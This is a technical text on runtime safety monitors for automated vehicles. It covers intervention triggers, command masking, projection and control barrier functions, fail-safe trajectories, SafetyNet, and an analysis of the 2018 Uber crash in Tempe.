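The distance formula assumes that the car will respond by braking in its lane. A more general trigger allows for any response the fallback can make. A state is recoverable if the fallback has at least one manoeuvre that maintains the invariant from then on, whatever other road users do within stated limits. The monitor accepts the controller's command if the car will still be in a recoverable state when the monitor can next act, and otherwise intervenes. If the car is on a straight road and can only brake, a state is recoverable when the gap is at least the minimum safe distance.

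A second manoeuvre enlarges the set, so the monitor can wait longer before intervening. Suppose the car could avoid the obstacle by moving 2 m sideways at a steady acceleration of 3 m/s². That takes about 1.2 s, so with the delay the car would have to begin just under 30 m away instead of 40 m. The monitor would need far more sensing than a braking monitor, because it would have to confirm that the neighbouring lane is free and will stay free, and that the car can straighten up afterwards.

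Hoffmann and colleagues summarise several methods that make such checks while the car drives. Althoff and Magdici (2016) compute the region that each road user could reach over the next few seconds and test whether the car's planned trajectory crosses it. A pedestrian who might run at 5 m/s in any direction could be anywhere in a circle 30 m across after 3 s. That is wider than most streets, so a monitor that kept the car out of the whole circle would rarely let it move. Pek and colleagues (2020) leave out unrealistic and illegal manoeuvres, which shrinks these regions and speeds up the calculation, but their safety guarantee does not cover a driver who makes an illegal manoeuvre.

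Gruber and Althoff (2018) address the same excess of caution in another way. A long plan that looks unsafe now may prove safe once the other cars' paths become clearer, so the car can begin it as long as a short fail-safe plan is available from the part it has committed to. The natural trigger is then the failure to find a new fail-safe plan in time, in which case the car carries out the last one that passed the check.

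### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain outputs

Other triggers are based on the controller rather than the road. The monitor can compare the camera image, or the network's internal representation of it, with the training data and treat a large difference as a warning. It can also look for uncertainty in the output, for example when several separately trained networks produce different trajectories for the same scene. These tests don't require a model of the brakes or a measurement of the gap, but they assume that the controller errs mainly when the scene is unfamiliar or the networks' outputs differ.

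Uncertainty is only loosely linked to danger. A network can be confidently wrong about an ordinary scene, and a carnival parade on the far pavement can be unlike anything in the training data even though the road ahead is clear. If all the networks in the running example fail to detect the obstacle, their outputs agree and the monitor doesn't intervene before the impact. An unfamiliarity score also doesn't measure distance, so it can't show whether the car has five seconds left or half a second.

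The designer has to set the threshold from data rather than physics. Suppose the threshold is the score that 999 out of 1,000 normal images stay below. At ten images a second, the monitor will warn once every 100 s on average during normal driving. That is too often for the car to brake at each warning, but a warning may still justify a milder response, such as blocking lane changes, lowering the permitted speed or using more cautious values in the distance formula.

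### Blocking early and braking late

A monitor can block a command on weak evidence because a needless block usually does little harm. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s when its monitor detects something in the lane 100 m ahead that might be an obstacle or a plastic bag. Without a block, the controller keeps accelerating at 1 m/s², and the car reaches its braking threshold about 50 m from the object at over 22 m/s. If the monitor blocks the acceleration and the car stays at 20 m/s, it reaches the threshold about 39 m from the object. The block gives the monitor more than half a second longer to take measurements before it must decide whether to brake. If the object turns out to be a plastic bag, the car is only about 2 m/s slower than it would have been.

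Needless hard braking can do harm, so the designer will want that trigger as late as the calculation allows. But a trigger that late leaves no margin for error. If the brakes take 0.5 s to respond instead of 0.3 s, a monitor that waits until 40.4 m will not prevent the collision.

Staged triggers reduce this conflict. In one possible design for 20 m/s, the monitor blocks acceleration 100 m from the obstacle, brakes at a moderate 3 m/s² from 73 m, and applies the full 6 m/s² only if moderate braking isn't enough. In the running example, the obstacle becomes visible at 60 m, so the monitor begins moderate braking immediately. This doesn't quite stop the car in time, so full braking becomes necessary about 24 m from the obstacle. By then the car has slowed to 15 m/s, and the monitor has had 2 s to confirm that the obstacle exists. The gentler braking has also given any driver behind 2 s of warning.

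Blocking a command early can be dangerous in some situations. A car halfway across a junction may need to accelerate to get clear of crossing traffic, and a car joining a motorway may need to reach the speed of the lane it enters. The monitor must check for such cases before it blocks a command, even if blocking seems a mild first stage.

### Persistence and hysteresis

A persistence check requires the trigger condition to hold for several measurements in a row, or for most of the last few, before the monitor acts. This works well against isolated errors. If one reading in a thousand is false and the errors are independent, a monitor that takes ten readings a second will get 36 false readings an hour, but three in a row only about once every 28,000 hours.

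Sensor errors are rarely independent, though. A metal plate in the road can return a misleading radar echo the whole time a car is approaching it. Suppose the same share of readings is false, but each false reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The false readings then come in about 3.6 runs an hour, and about 2.9 of those last for at least three readings, so the check removes only about a fifth of the false alarms.

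The wait also adds to the delay in the distance formula. Requiring three readings in a row at ten a second adds 0.2 s and raises the threshold from 40.4 m to 45.1 m. Requiring five raises it to about 50 m. The wait does no harm if the obstacle is detected beyond the raised threshold. In the running example, the monitor first detects the obstacle at 60 m and has about 0.8 s before it must brake, even with the controller accelerating, so it has time to collect more readings. An obstacle that first appears at 42 m doesn't leave enough time.

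The monitor needs a separate rule for ending an intervention. Suppose it brakes for the stationary obstacle at 40.4 m and the brakes deliver 8 m/s² instead of the assured 6 m/s². After about 0.85 s of braking, the car is travelling at 13.5 m/s about 20 m from the obstacle, and the distance is safe again according to the formula. A monitor with a single threshold would release the brakes at that point. The controller, which still hasn't detected the obstacle, would accelerate, and the monitor would have to brake again a moment later.

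Hysteresis prevents this by using one threshold for starting and a stricter one for stopping. For example, the monitor might release the brakes only when the gap exceeds the minimum by 10 m, or when the obstacle has been out of the lane for a full second. In RSS, the required response lasts only until the distance is safe again, so a designer who uses RSS as a trigger has to add the hysteresis. If the two thresholds are too far apart, the car may keep braking long after the hazard has gone.

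### Alarms that stay valid at every step

Even a very reliable test produces false alarms if the monitor repeats it often enough. If the monitor runs ten independent tests a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in an hour of driving is 3.5%. With the customary 5% error rate per test, the chance is 40% after a single second. The designer could keep the overall chance at or below 5% by dividing the 5% among all the tests, but would have to fix the number of tests in advance, and each test would become very insensitive.

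Anytime-valid tests limit the total chance of a false alarm across all steps, so the monitor can check after every measurement. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies them to barrier certificates, which are used to prove that a system is safe. A barrier certificate is a function *B* that gives every state a value of at least 0, and every state outside the safe set at least 1. If the expected value of *B* never rises from one step to the next, a system that starts in state *x*₀ stays safe with a probability of at least 1 − *B*(*x*₀). The monitor tests whether the expected value has started to rise, which may happen when a network has learned *B* from data or when conditions have changed since.

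The test resembles a series of bets against the certificate. It begins with a capital *M* of 1. Before each step the monitor chooses a stake *λ* of zero or more from past data alone, and after the step it multiplies the capital by 1 + *λδ*, where *δ* is the change in *B*. With a stake of 5, a rise of 0.02 multiplies the capital by 1.1, and an equal fall multiplies it by 0.9. If the certificate holds, no betting strategy makes money on average, and a result called Ville's inequality gives

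P(*M* ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*.

For *α* = 5%, the monitor raises the alarm when the capital reaches 20. Cao and colleagues raise the stake when *B* has been rising recently and stop betting when it has been falling. On simulated systems with a valid certificate, this strategy gave a false-alarm rate of at most 0.9% over 400 steps, well below the 5% bound.

The alarm is a response to evidence against the certificate, not a prediction of a crash, so the system can reach the edge of the safe set without triggering it. The stake may not exceed 1/*B*, which keeps the capital from going negative. If *B* rises without a pause from 0.1 to 1, the capital can therefore grow at most tenfold, which is too little to trigger the alarm. This isn't an error in the test, because a certificate with a starting value of 0.1 promises safety with a probability of only 90%, and a single failure isn't strong enough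 evidence to reject it at the 5% level.

A designer can also vary the threshold over time. A patient monitor requires more evidence early on and ends at 1/*α*, which delays alarms but keeps the guarantee. An impatient one requires less at first, which allows earlier detection but raised the bound on false alarms from 5% to 13.6% in the setting that Cao and colleagues tested. They show that no threshold fixed in advance can drop below 1/*α* at any step and still keep the guarantee in every case.

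They also tested the impatient version on a robot arm under a learned controller, with deliberate faults such as rotated commands and a constant push on the hand. Without a stop, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When the alarm triggered a protective stop, it left in 19. In some of those 19 runs, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger the alarm. About 36% of runs were unsafe with the patient version, compared with about 11% with the impatient one.

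These experiments didn't involve cars, and the guarantee covers one episode at a time. If an episode is a trip and *α* is 5%, a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day could average up to 50 false alarms a day. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5% across all 1,000 trips, the designer could divide *α* by 1,000, which raises the alarm level from 20 to 20,000. Capital that grows at a constant rate then takes more than three times as long to reach it. Such an alarm is too slow to trigger emergency braking, but it suits the early, mild stages of a monitor, where it could widen margins or slow the car.

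### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 20 m/s, the same speed as in the running example. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

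| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | Radar detected the pedestrian, about 107 m away, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | 19.9 m/s | Lidar detected an unknown object, which the system treated as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 20.0 m/s | The classification alternated between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 to 2.5 s | 19.9 m/s | The system classified her as a bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
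| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | The system classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | The system found her fully in its path and steering no longer possible; it recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | The suppression ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 17.4 m/s | The operator took the steering wheel |

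Uber's system defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber's developers had introduced this "action suppression" because they feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the suppression began. If the hazard remained after one second, the system braked at its limit only if that would still prevent the crash. It was not designed to brake hard merely to reduce the impact.

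Uber's one-second suppression acted as a persistence check, but the trigger distance did not allow for the delay. In the running example, an extra second of delay increases the trigger distance from 40 m to about 65 m. Uber's system began the one-second delay when the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian.

The limit on how quickly braking could build up was nearly as harmful. At 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 s to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², longer than the time left before impact. A rough calculation from the NTSB figures suggests that immediate braking under this limit would have lowered the impact speed only from 17.4 m/s to about 15.5 m/s, compared with about 10 m/s under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash.

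The input to the trigger was wrong, so a better threshold alone would not have saved the pedestrian. Based on the NTSB's braking figures, an attentive driver could have stopped short of her by braking fully about 2 s before impact. At that moment the system still predicted a bicycle moving along the next lane. It discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A separate monitor that recorded the object's positions would have had evidence that something was moving sideways towards the car's lane. Even a count of the classification changes would have given reason to slow down several seconds earlier.

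The Volvo had such a second system from the factory, with staged triggers, but Uber disabled it whenever the automated system was driving. The two companies said that the systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere, and that the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and started braking 1.4 s before. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for the pedestrian to walk out of its path, and in the other three it hit her at less than 4.5 m/s.

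The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while her phone streamed a video, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. It accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a system under development. However, Uber's design also did not brake to reduce the severity of a crash, disabled the factory system, and relied on a single operator, who was distracted.

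After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, kept Volvo's system active, and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the two systems' braking commands. It also shortened the suppression in steps and then removed it. Uber reported that this did not increase false alarms, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph (11 m/s), where the distance formula gives about 14 m instead of 40 m.

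## Choosing the command that replaces the controller's

When its trigger condition holds, the monitor's mildest response is to remove the controller's unsafe options and let the controller choose among the rest. A stronger response is to change a single command, either to the nearest safe value or to a fixed one. The strongest is to take control for several seconds and stop the car or steer it around the hazard.

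### From masking to a full manoeuvre

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 works on keeping a learned controller safe during training and in use, and sorts the methods by how they change the controller's commands. Every method relies on a test *φ*(*s*, *a*), which equals 1 if the method can verify that command *a* is safe in state *s*, and 0 otherwise. The test may reject a safe command but must never accept an unsafe one. A command passes only if every state it can lead to offers at least one further safe command. This closure condition also determines whether blocking a command is enough.

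Masking applies the test before the controller chooses. If the controller picks from a short list of commands, each with a probability *π*(*a*|*s*), the mask sets the failing commands to zero and scales up the rest:

*π*ₘ(*a*|*s*) = *φ*(*s*, *a*) *π*(*a*|*s*) / Σ *π*(*a*′|*s*),

where the sum runs over the commands that pass.

Projection lets the controller choose any command, then executes the safe command nearest to that choice. Replacement discards a command that fails the safety check. The substitute can be a random draw from the safe commands or the output of a fail-safe controller, such as full braking. The monitor can also substitute a complete trajectory, which fixes the car's path and speed until the car has stopped or passed the hazard.

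Suppose the car in the running example is 60 m from the obstacle and the test passes only commands that brake at 2 m/s² or more. The controller can choose +1, 0, −3 or −6 m/s², with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%.

| Method | What the car does next |
|---|---|
| Masking | Brakes at 3 m/s² (80% probability) or 6 m/s² (20%) |
| Projection | Brakes at 2 m/s² |
| Replacement, random | Brakes at any rate from 2 to 6 m/s² |
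| Replacement, fail-safe | Brakes at 6 m/s² |
| Complete trajectory | Follows a stored plan to a standstill or around the obstacle |

The car slows down in every row, even the first, because at 60 m the mask has removed every command that would keep the car at its current speed.

Masking is a poor fit for an independent monitor because the mask works inside the controller, and a controller with a software fault may fail to apply it. A designer who uses a mask still needs a check outside the controller on its output command.

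Continuous commands are harder to mask than a list of separate commands. Krasowski and colleagues found no existing method for masking them and proposed one that rescales the controller's whole range of commands to fit the safe range. Both ranges must have the same centre. If the car's commands run from −6 to +2 m/s², the centre is −2. At 60 m the safe commands run from −6 to −2, and the only part of that range centred on −2 is −2 itself, so the controller would have only one command available.

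### The control barrier function

Projection needs a rule for which commands are safe, and control engineers often use a control barrier function. Ames and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, demonstrated the approach on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The designer chooses a function *h* of the car's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The car's state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command. A command is acceptable if

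∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*)).

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes under the command. The function *α* is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. Its simplest form is a constant *κ* times *h*, and the condition then lets *h* fall, but more slowly as *h* nears zero. A car that starts with a positive *h* and always meets the condition keeps *h* at or above *h*(0)e^(−*κt*), so *h* never becomes negative.

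The filter picks the acceptable command closest to the controller's:

*u*\* = argmin ‖*u* − *u*_controller‖², subject to the condition above.

Because the condition is linear in *u*, this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly. *Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks* (2022) describes the same filter for trucks that follow other vehicles. The filter passes the controller's command unchanged whenever the command meets the condition.

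For the car and the stationary obstacle, a suitable function is the gap minus the braking distance:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), with *b* = 6 m/s².

The gap alone would not do. It shrinks at the rate *v* whatever the acceleration is at that moment, so the condition would put no limit on the command. With the braking distance included, *h* changes at the rate −*v* − *va*/*b*, where *a* is the commanded acceleration. Setting this at or above −*κh* and solving for *a* gives

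*a* ≤ *b*(*κh*/*v* − 1).

If we ignore the delay, the limit is 0.15*d* − 11 for *κ* = 0.5 per second and *v* = 20 m/s. The controller in the running example commands +1 m/s².

| Gap | Highest acceleration allowed | Effect on the command of +1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | +4 m/s² | Passes |
| 80 m | +1 m/s² | Only just passes |
| 76 m | +0.4 m/s² | The car accelerates more gently |
| 73 m | 0 | The car holds its speed |
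| 60 m | −2 m/s² | The car brakes moderately |
| 40 m | −5 m/s² | The car brakes hard |
| 33 m | −6 m/s² | The car uses all of its assured braking |

Between 80 and about 73 m, the filter only limits or blocks acceleration, which is an inhibition. Below 73 m the car must slow down. Coasting is enough until about 71 m, after which the filter has to apply the brakes. The same formula therefore produces both inhibition and active intervention, with no switch between modes. The designer has to give the filter access to the brakes and show that it is safe both when it inhibits and when it intervenes.

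Because *h* includes *b*, the limit never falls below −6 m/s² while *h* is positive. The filter therefore never requires more than the assured braking, and the optimisation always has a solution. If the designer had assumed 8 m/s² in *h* and the brakes delivered only 6 m/s², the filter would let the car get too close and then require more braking than the brakes could deliver.

If the obstacle first becomes visible at 60 m and the controller keeps commanding +1 m/s², the filter first brakes at 2 m/s² and builds up to a little over 4 m/s². It then eases off, and the car creeps towards the obstacle more and more slowly. In theory the car never reaches it, but in practice a designer would subtract a standing distance of a metre or two from *h*.

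The constant *κ* sets how early the filter acts. The table gives the distances at 20 m/s.

| *κ* | Filter starts to limit +1 m/s² | Car must slow down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 per second | 127 m | 113 m |
| 0.5 per second | 80 m | 73 m |
| 1 per second | 57 m | 53 m |
| 2 per second | 45 m | 43 m |

A high *κ* leaves the car unrestricted for longer and then brakes it abruptly. As *κ* grows, the filter becomes a switch that does nothing until 33 m and then applies full braking. A low *κ* gives a smoother ride, but the monitor has to detect the obstacle from further away and restricts the car more often.

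The 0.3 s delay reduces this margin. If the filter first reacts at 60 m, the car is 54 m away and travelling at 20.3 m/s when the brakes take effect, and the limit has tightened from −2 to −3.1 m/s². The car can still brake that hard, but if the filter first reacts at 33 m, there is no margin left to cover the delay. A real filter should therefore calculate *h* for the moment when its command will take effect.

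The designer can take *h* from the braking distance for one stationary obstacle in the lane, or from the RSS distance for a moving car ahead. Krasowski and colleagues note that a suitable function is much harder to find when obstacles move freely. There is no simple formula like these for a junction with crossing cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

### Comparing masking, projection and replacement

Krasowski and colleagues also compared the three ways of changing a command on two standard control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) that moves in a vertical plane. They trained controllers with five reinforcement-learning algorithms, two of which were versions of the same algorithm, and repeated each training run with ten random seeds. All three methods used the same set of safe states. The replacement method used a random safe command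 in the main comparison and a fail-safe controller in a separate test.

The protected controllers never left the safe set, while the unprotected ones did during training, even after their performance had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least often. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the safety method intervened improved the results further. The team recommends combining this penalty with replacement by a fail-safe command, because the combination is simple and was among the best performers.

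Projection did worse for two reasons that also matter for cars. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution, so the program fell back on an earlier result or a fail-safe controller. Projection also puts the command on the edge of the safe range. This leaves a smaller safe range at the next step, and a few unsafe commands in a row can shrink it to almost nothing. Similarly, a filter with a high *κ* lets the car keep approaching until full braking is the only option left.

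The ranking may not carry over to a driving monitor. The experiment measured how well controllers learn under each method, and random replacement helps partly because the learner tries a wide variety of commands. A monitor added to a finished controller gains nothing from variety, and random braking on a public road would be hard to defend. The survey also mentions two comparisons on driving tasks, with conflicting results. Brosowsky's team found that controllers learned adaptive cruise control slightly faster with masking than with projection. Wang found that controllers reached their goals less often with masking than with projection, possibly because the masked controller had only three commands to choose from.

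*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoSafe, a method that blends the controller's command with a safe command. It executes (1 − *λ*) times the controller's command plus *λ* times the safe command, and raises *λ* from 0 to 1 as the system nears the edge of the safe set. The paper compares AutoSafe with replacement and barrier-function projection on four simulated tasks: a cart that balances a pole, blood-sugar control, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot.

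AutoSafe had no safety violations on any of the four tasks. Replacement had none on the first two, an average of 50 on the quadrotor and almost none on the legged robot. Projection had violations on all four, including about 17,500 on the legged robot. The team tested its own method, and none of the tasks involved driving. Still, the projection results are a useful warning after Krasowski's perfect record, because a projection's safety depends on the model and the barrier function behind it.

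Blending the two commands can steer a car into an obstacle if the controller steers left around it and the fallback steers right. Blending can also brake too little. A blend of 60% of +1 m/s² and 40% of −6 m/s² gives −1.8 m/s², slightly less braking than the filter above requires at 60 m. AutoSafe therefore switches entirely to the safe command when its monitor detects an imminent violation.

### Training the controller with its safety layer

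A developer can add a safety layer to a finished controller or include it from the start of training. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) compares the two in theory for controllers that imitate human drivers. The imitation error grows at most in proportion to the length of the drive if the layer is present during training, but can grow with the square of the length if the layer is added afterwards.

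The cause is the same drift that makes replay tests misleading. The safety layer takes the car into situations that the controller never encountered in training, such as standing still 10 m behind an obstacle after an emergency stop, and the controller hasn't learned how to continue from there. These are worst-case bounds on how closely the car imitates a human, and the car stays safe either way as long as the layer works. Training with the layer may also make the controller less independent of the monitor, because it may come to rely on the monitor to catch its mistakes. The reward penalty in Krasowski's experiments is one way to discourage that.

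Geiger and Straehle also show how a layer can find a range of safe commands by checking only a few. It checks a command by testing whether a fallback manoeuvre would still keep the car safe if other drivers did the worst they could. Suppose braking at 4 m/s² leaves a margin of 5 m, and changing the command by 1 m/s² can reduce the margin by at most 10 m. Every command within 0.5 m/s² of the one checked must then be safe. On recorded motorway traffic, the method stayed safe and imitated drivers almost as well as versions without safety constraints.

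### Trajectories that always end in a safe state

A single command is enough for a hazard that the car can handle by braking in its lane. For anything more complicated, the monitor needs a whole manoeuvre, prepared before the emergency starts. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich developed the main method between about 2016 and 2020. In *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Magdici and Althoff have the car plan for what other drivers will most probably do, but always keep ready an emergency manoeuvre that stops the car without a collision if those drivers do something else.

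In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), each new plan has an intended part, which lasts until the next planning step, and a fail-safe part, which leads from there to a safe state. The car may begin the plan only if neither part crosses any region that another road user could reach. If the check fails, the planner gradually moves the intended acceleration towards the fail-safe one until a plan passes. If none does, the car follows the fail-safe part of the previous plan.

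In the running example, suppose the planner works in steps of 0.5 s, a separate sensor detects the obstacle at 60 m, and we again ignore the delay. The first plan is to follow the controller's +1 m/s² for half a second and then brake at 6 m/s². It needs about 45 m, so it passes. Half a second later, the gap is 49.9 m and the same kind of plan needs 47.1 m, so it also passes. At the next step, the gap is 39.5 m and the plan needs about 49 m, so it fails. The car then carries out the braking from the previous plan, which has already been checked, and stops almost 3 m from the obstacle.

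The planner could also have searched for a gentler plan at that last step. Braking at about 4.4 m/s² for the next half second would still have left room for a full stop. The intervention would have started more smoothly, but the car would have remained close to its limit.

Unlike a filter that calculates each correction on the spot, this method leaves the car with a checked plan if the calculation takes too long or the planner crashes, provided that some working computer can carry it out. The guarantee rests on the same kind of step-by-step argument as the closed set of safe states. The car begins safe, and at each step it either finds a new way to stop or uses the old one.

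Pek and colleagues' *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) applied the idea to arbitrary urban traffic. The method adds a layer on top of an existing planner, which supplies the intended trajectories. It is designed to ensure "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey traffic rules.

*Tackling Occlusions* makes the safe state depend on the manoeuvre, so it isn't always a stop. If a car has begun to cross a busy junction, for example, its fail-safe plan should end on the far side. The same paper describes a trade-off in how hard the fail-safe part of a plan may brake. If it may use only comfortable braking, fewer plans pass the check and the car switches to its fallback more often. If it may brake as hard as the car can, the car rarely switches, but it brakes violently when it does.

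Geiger and Straehle, drawing on work by Pek and Althoff, note that a small set of fallbacks, such as emergency braking and simple swerves, is often enough. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) builds fallbacks into the structure of the driving software by requiring each behaviour the car can choose to supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its planned one. A verifier rejects the behaviour if its fail-safe trajectory could collide with another road user under worst-case assumptions. If the planned behaviour fails, lower layers of the software can use the fail-safe trajectory.

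### SafetyNet

Proofs of this kind require a worst-case prediction for everyone nearby. A rule-based check is weaker but easier to build. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early road test of such a check in San Francisco by Woven Planet, a Toyota company. The system combined a planner trained on 300 hours of human driving with a fallback layer. This layer checks each trajectory the planner produces for movements the car can't or shouldn't make, traffic violations such as running a red light, and likely collisions.

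If the network's trajectory fails SafetyNet's checks, the layer generates simple alternatives that follow the lane. Some keep the car's speed, some keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, and some make an emergency stop. The layer runs the same checks on these and executes the passing one closest to the network's trajectory, so it projects that trajectory onto a short list of complete manoeuvres.

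The team measured the effect by simulating drives from 80 hours of recordings.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | With the fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer prevented 95% of the collisions. It also made harsh braking much rarer, so an intervention doesn't have to be rougher than the command it replaces. But it also increased passiveness by 29.5%. The team counted the car as passive when it was more than 5 m/s slower than the human driver had been and had fallen behind that driver's position. Networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving crashed far more often without the layer, but with it their collisions were also close to zero.

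The remaining rate is one collision in about 220 miles. This is a poor guide to the rate on a real road, because the count includes any approach to within 5 cm and the other simulated cars could brake but not steer to avoid a crash. The layer does miss some hazards, however. In one failure, the network had already brought the car close to the centre line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance. The layer had no rule about closeness to the lane boundary. It also relies on the car's own perception and prediction software for information about other road users, so it can't check for an obstacle that the software misses.

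The team drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. That is far too much for a monitor meant only for emergencies, and a fallback that drives for several minutes in every hour has to drive well. The distance driven is too short to measure safety.

Companies have since built larger versions of the same arrangement. Waymo's validation layer and the parallel classical stack in the Mercedes-Benz CLA are separate components that check or back up a learned planner, though neither company has published figures like those in the table.

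### The car behind

Many of these fallbacks brake the car, which can itself cause a crash. Suppose the monitored car and a car 20 m behind it are both travelling at 20 m/s. The driver behind takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the monitored car also brakes at 6 m/s², it is 9 m/s slower than the car behind by the time that driver starts braking. Both cars then slow at the same rate, so the 9 m/s difference remains until they collide, about 3 s after the monitored car began braking.

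Softer braking avoids this. If the monitor limits braking to 3 m/s², the driver behind brakes harder than the monitored car, and the gap never falls below about 13 m. The table compares this gap with the distance the monitored car needs to stop for the obstacle, including the 0.3 s delay.

| Braking of the monitored car | Distance needed to stop | Car behind |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 40 m | Hits it at a relative 9 m/s |
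| 5 m/s² | 47 m | Hits it at a relative 5 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 58 m | Comes within 6.5 m |
| 3 m/s² | 75 m | Comes within 13 m |

An authority limit caps how hard, how abruptly or how long a monitor may brake or steer. In this example, a limit of 3 m/s² adds almost 35 m to the stopping distance, so the car would hit the obstacle, 60 m away, at more than 9 m/s. A limit of 4 m/s² happens to prevent both collisions, because the car stops just over 2 m short of the obstacle and the driver behind stops in time. This requires the monitor to start braking as soon as it detects the obstacle. If it waits until the obstacle is 40 m away, it can prevent only one of the two collisions.

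Hard braking is usually the better choice, because being hit from behind tends to do less harm than hitting an obstacle ahead. When two cars of equal weight collide at a relative 9 m/s and stay together, each changes speed by about 4.5 m/s. A car that hits something solid at 9 m/s loses all of that speed, and hitting a pedestrian would be far worse than being hit from behind. Under RSS, the driver behind would be to blame for following too closely, but that does little to help a designer justify braking for an obstacle that turns out not to exist.

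For false alarms, limiting how long the monitor brakes is more useful than limiting how hard it brakes. If the monitor brakes at 6 m/s² for one second, finds that the road is clear and then holds its new speed, the car behind comes no closer than 11 m. If it brakes for two seconds, the gap shrinks to 2 m. The monitor should therefore keep checking the hazard while it brakes, and it has about two seconds to correct a mistake. It must not release the brakes just because two seconds have passed, since the obstacle may be real.

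A fixed limit on the monitor's authority can also make it ineffective. Uber's system in Tempe could increase braking at only 5 m/s³, so it could hardly slow the car before the impact. Staged braking avoids this problem if the last stage has no such limit. If a rear-facing sensor detects a vehicle close behind, the monitor should start braking earlier. If that sensor fails, the monitor can assume a vehicle is there, but this assumption should only make it brake earlier, never more weakly than the obstacle ahead requires.

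### Braking or steering

At high speed, steering around an obstacle takes less road than stopping. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while swerving distance grows only in proportion to speed because the time needed to move sideways stays the same. The table uses the assured braking of 6 m/s² and a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s². It leaves out the delay, which adds the same distance to both maneuvers.

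| Speed | Brake to a stop | Move 2 m sideways | Move 2 m sideways and straighten up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8 m | 12 m | 16 m |
| 20 m/s | 33 m | 23 m | 33 m |
| 30 m/s | 75 m | 35 m | 49 m |

The third column makes steering look better than it is. A car that accelerates sideways all the way to the obstacle clears it, but is then drifting across the road at about 3.5 m/s. It needs another 2 m sideways to stop the drift, and ends up more than a lane's width from where it started. If the car has to be straight again by the time it reaches the obstacle, steering doesn't match braking until the car's speed is about 20 m/s.

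The car can't brake and steer at full strength at the same time, because both use the grip of the tyres. If the tyres can provide 7 m/s² in total, braking at 6 m/s² leaves about 3.6 m/s² for steering. On a wet road where they can provide only 4 m/s², steering at 3 m/s² leaves about 2.6 m/s² for braking.

Braking also does less harm than steering when the monitor acts too late or on a false alarm. A car that brakes too late still hits the obstacle more slowly, while one that steers too late hits it at nearly full speed, perhaps with a corner. A car that steers for a false alarm may enter a lane with another car in it. Steering needs far more sensing than braking. Most designers of simple monitors will have good reason to let the monitor brake and to leave steering to a prepared trajectory, for speeds and places where braking can't be enough.

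There is some evidence that a wider choice of actions is useful. In *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022) let a separate controller brake, accelerate or change lane. It acts according to the threat, measured by how much the surrounding traffic reduces the number of places the car can reach. If the car could reach 40 nearby places on an empty road but only 10 in traffic, the threat is (40 − 10)/40, or 0.75. In 1,000 simulated cases in which another car cut in sharply, the separate controller reduced accidents from 565 to 128.

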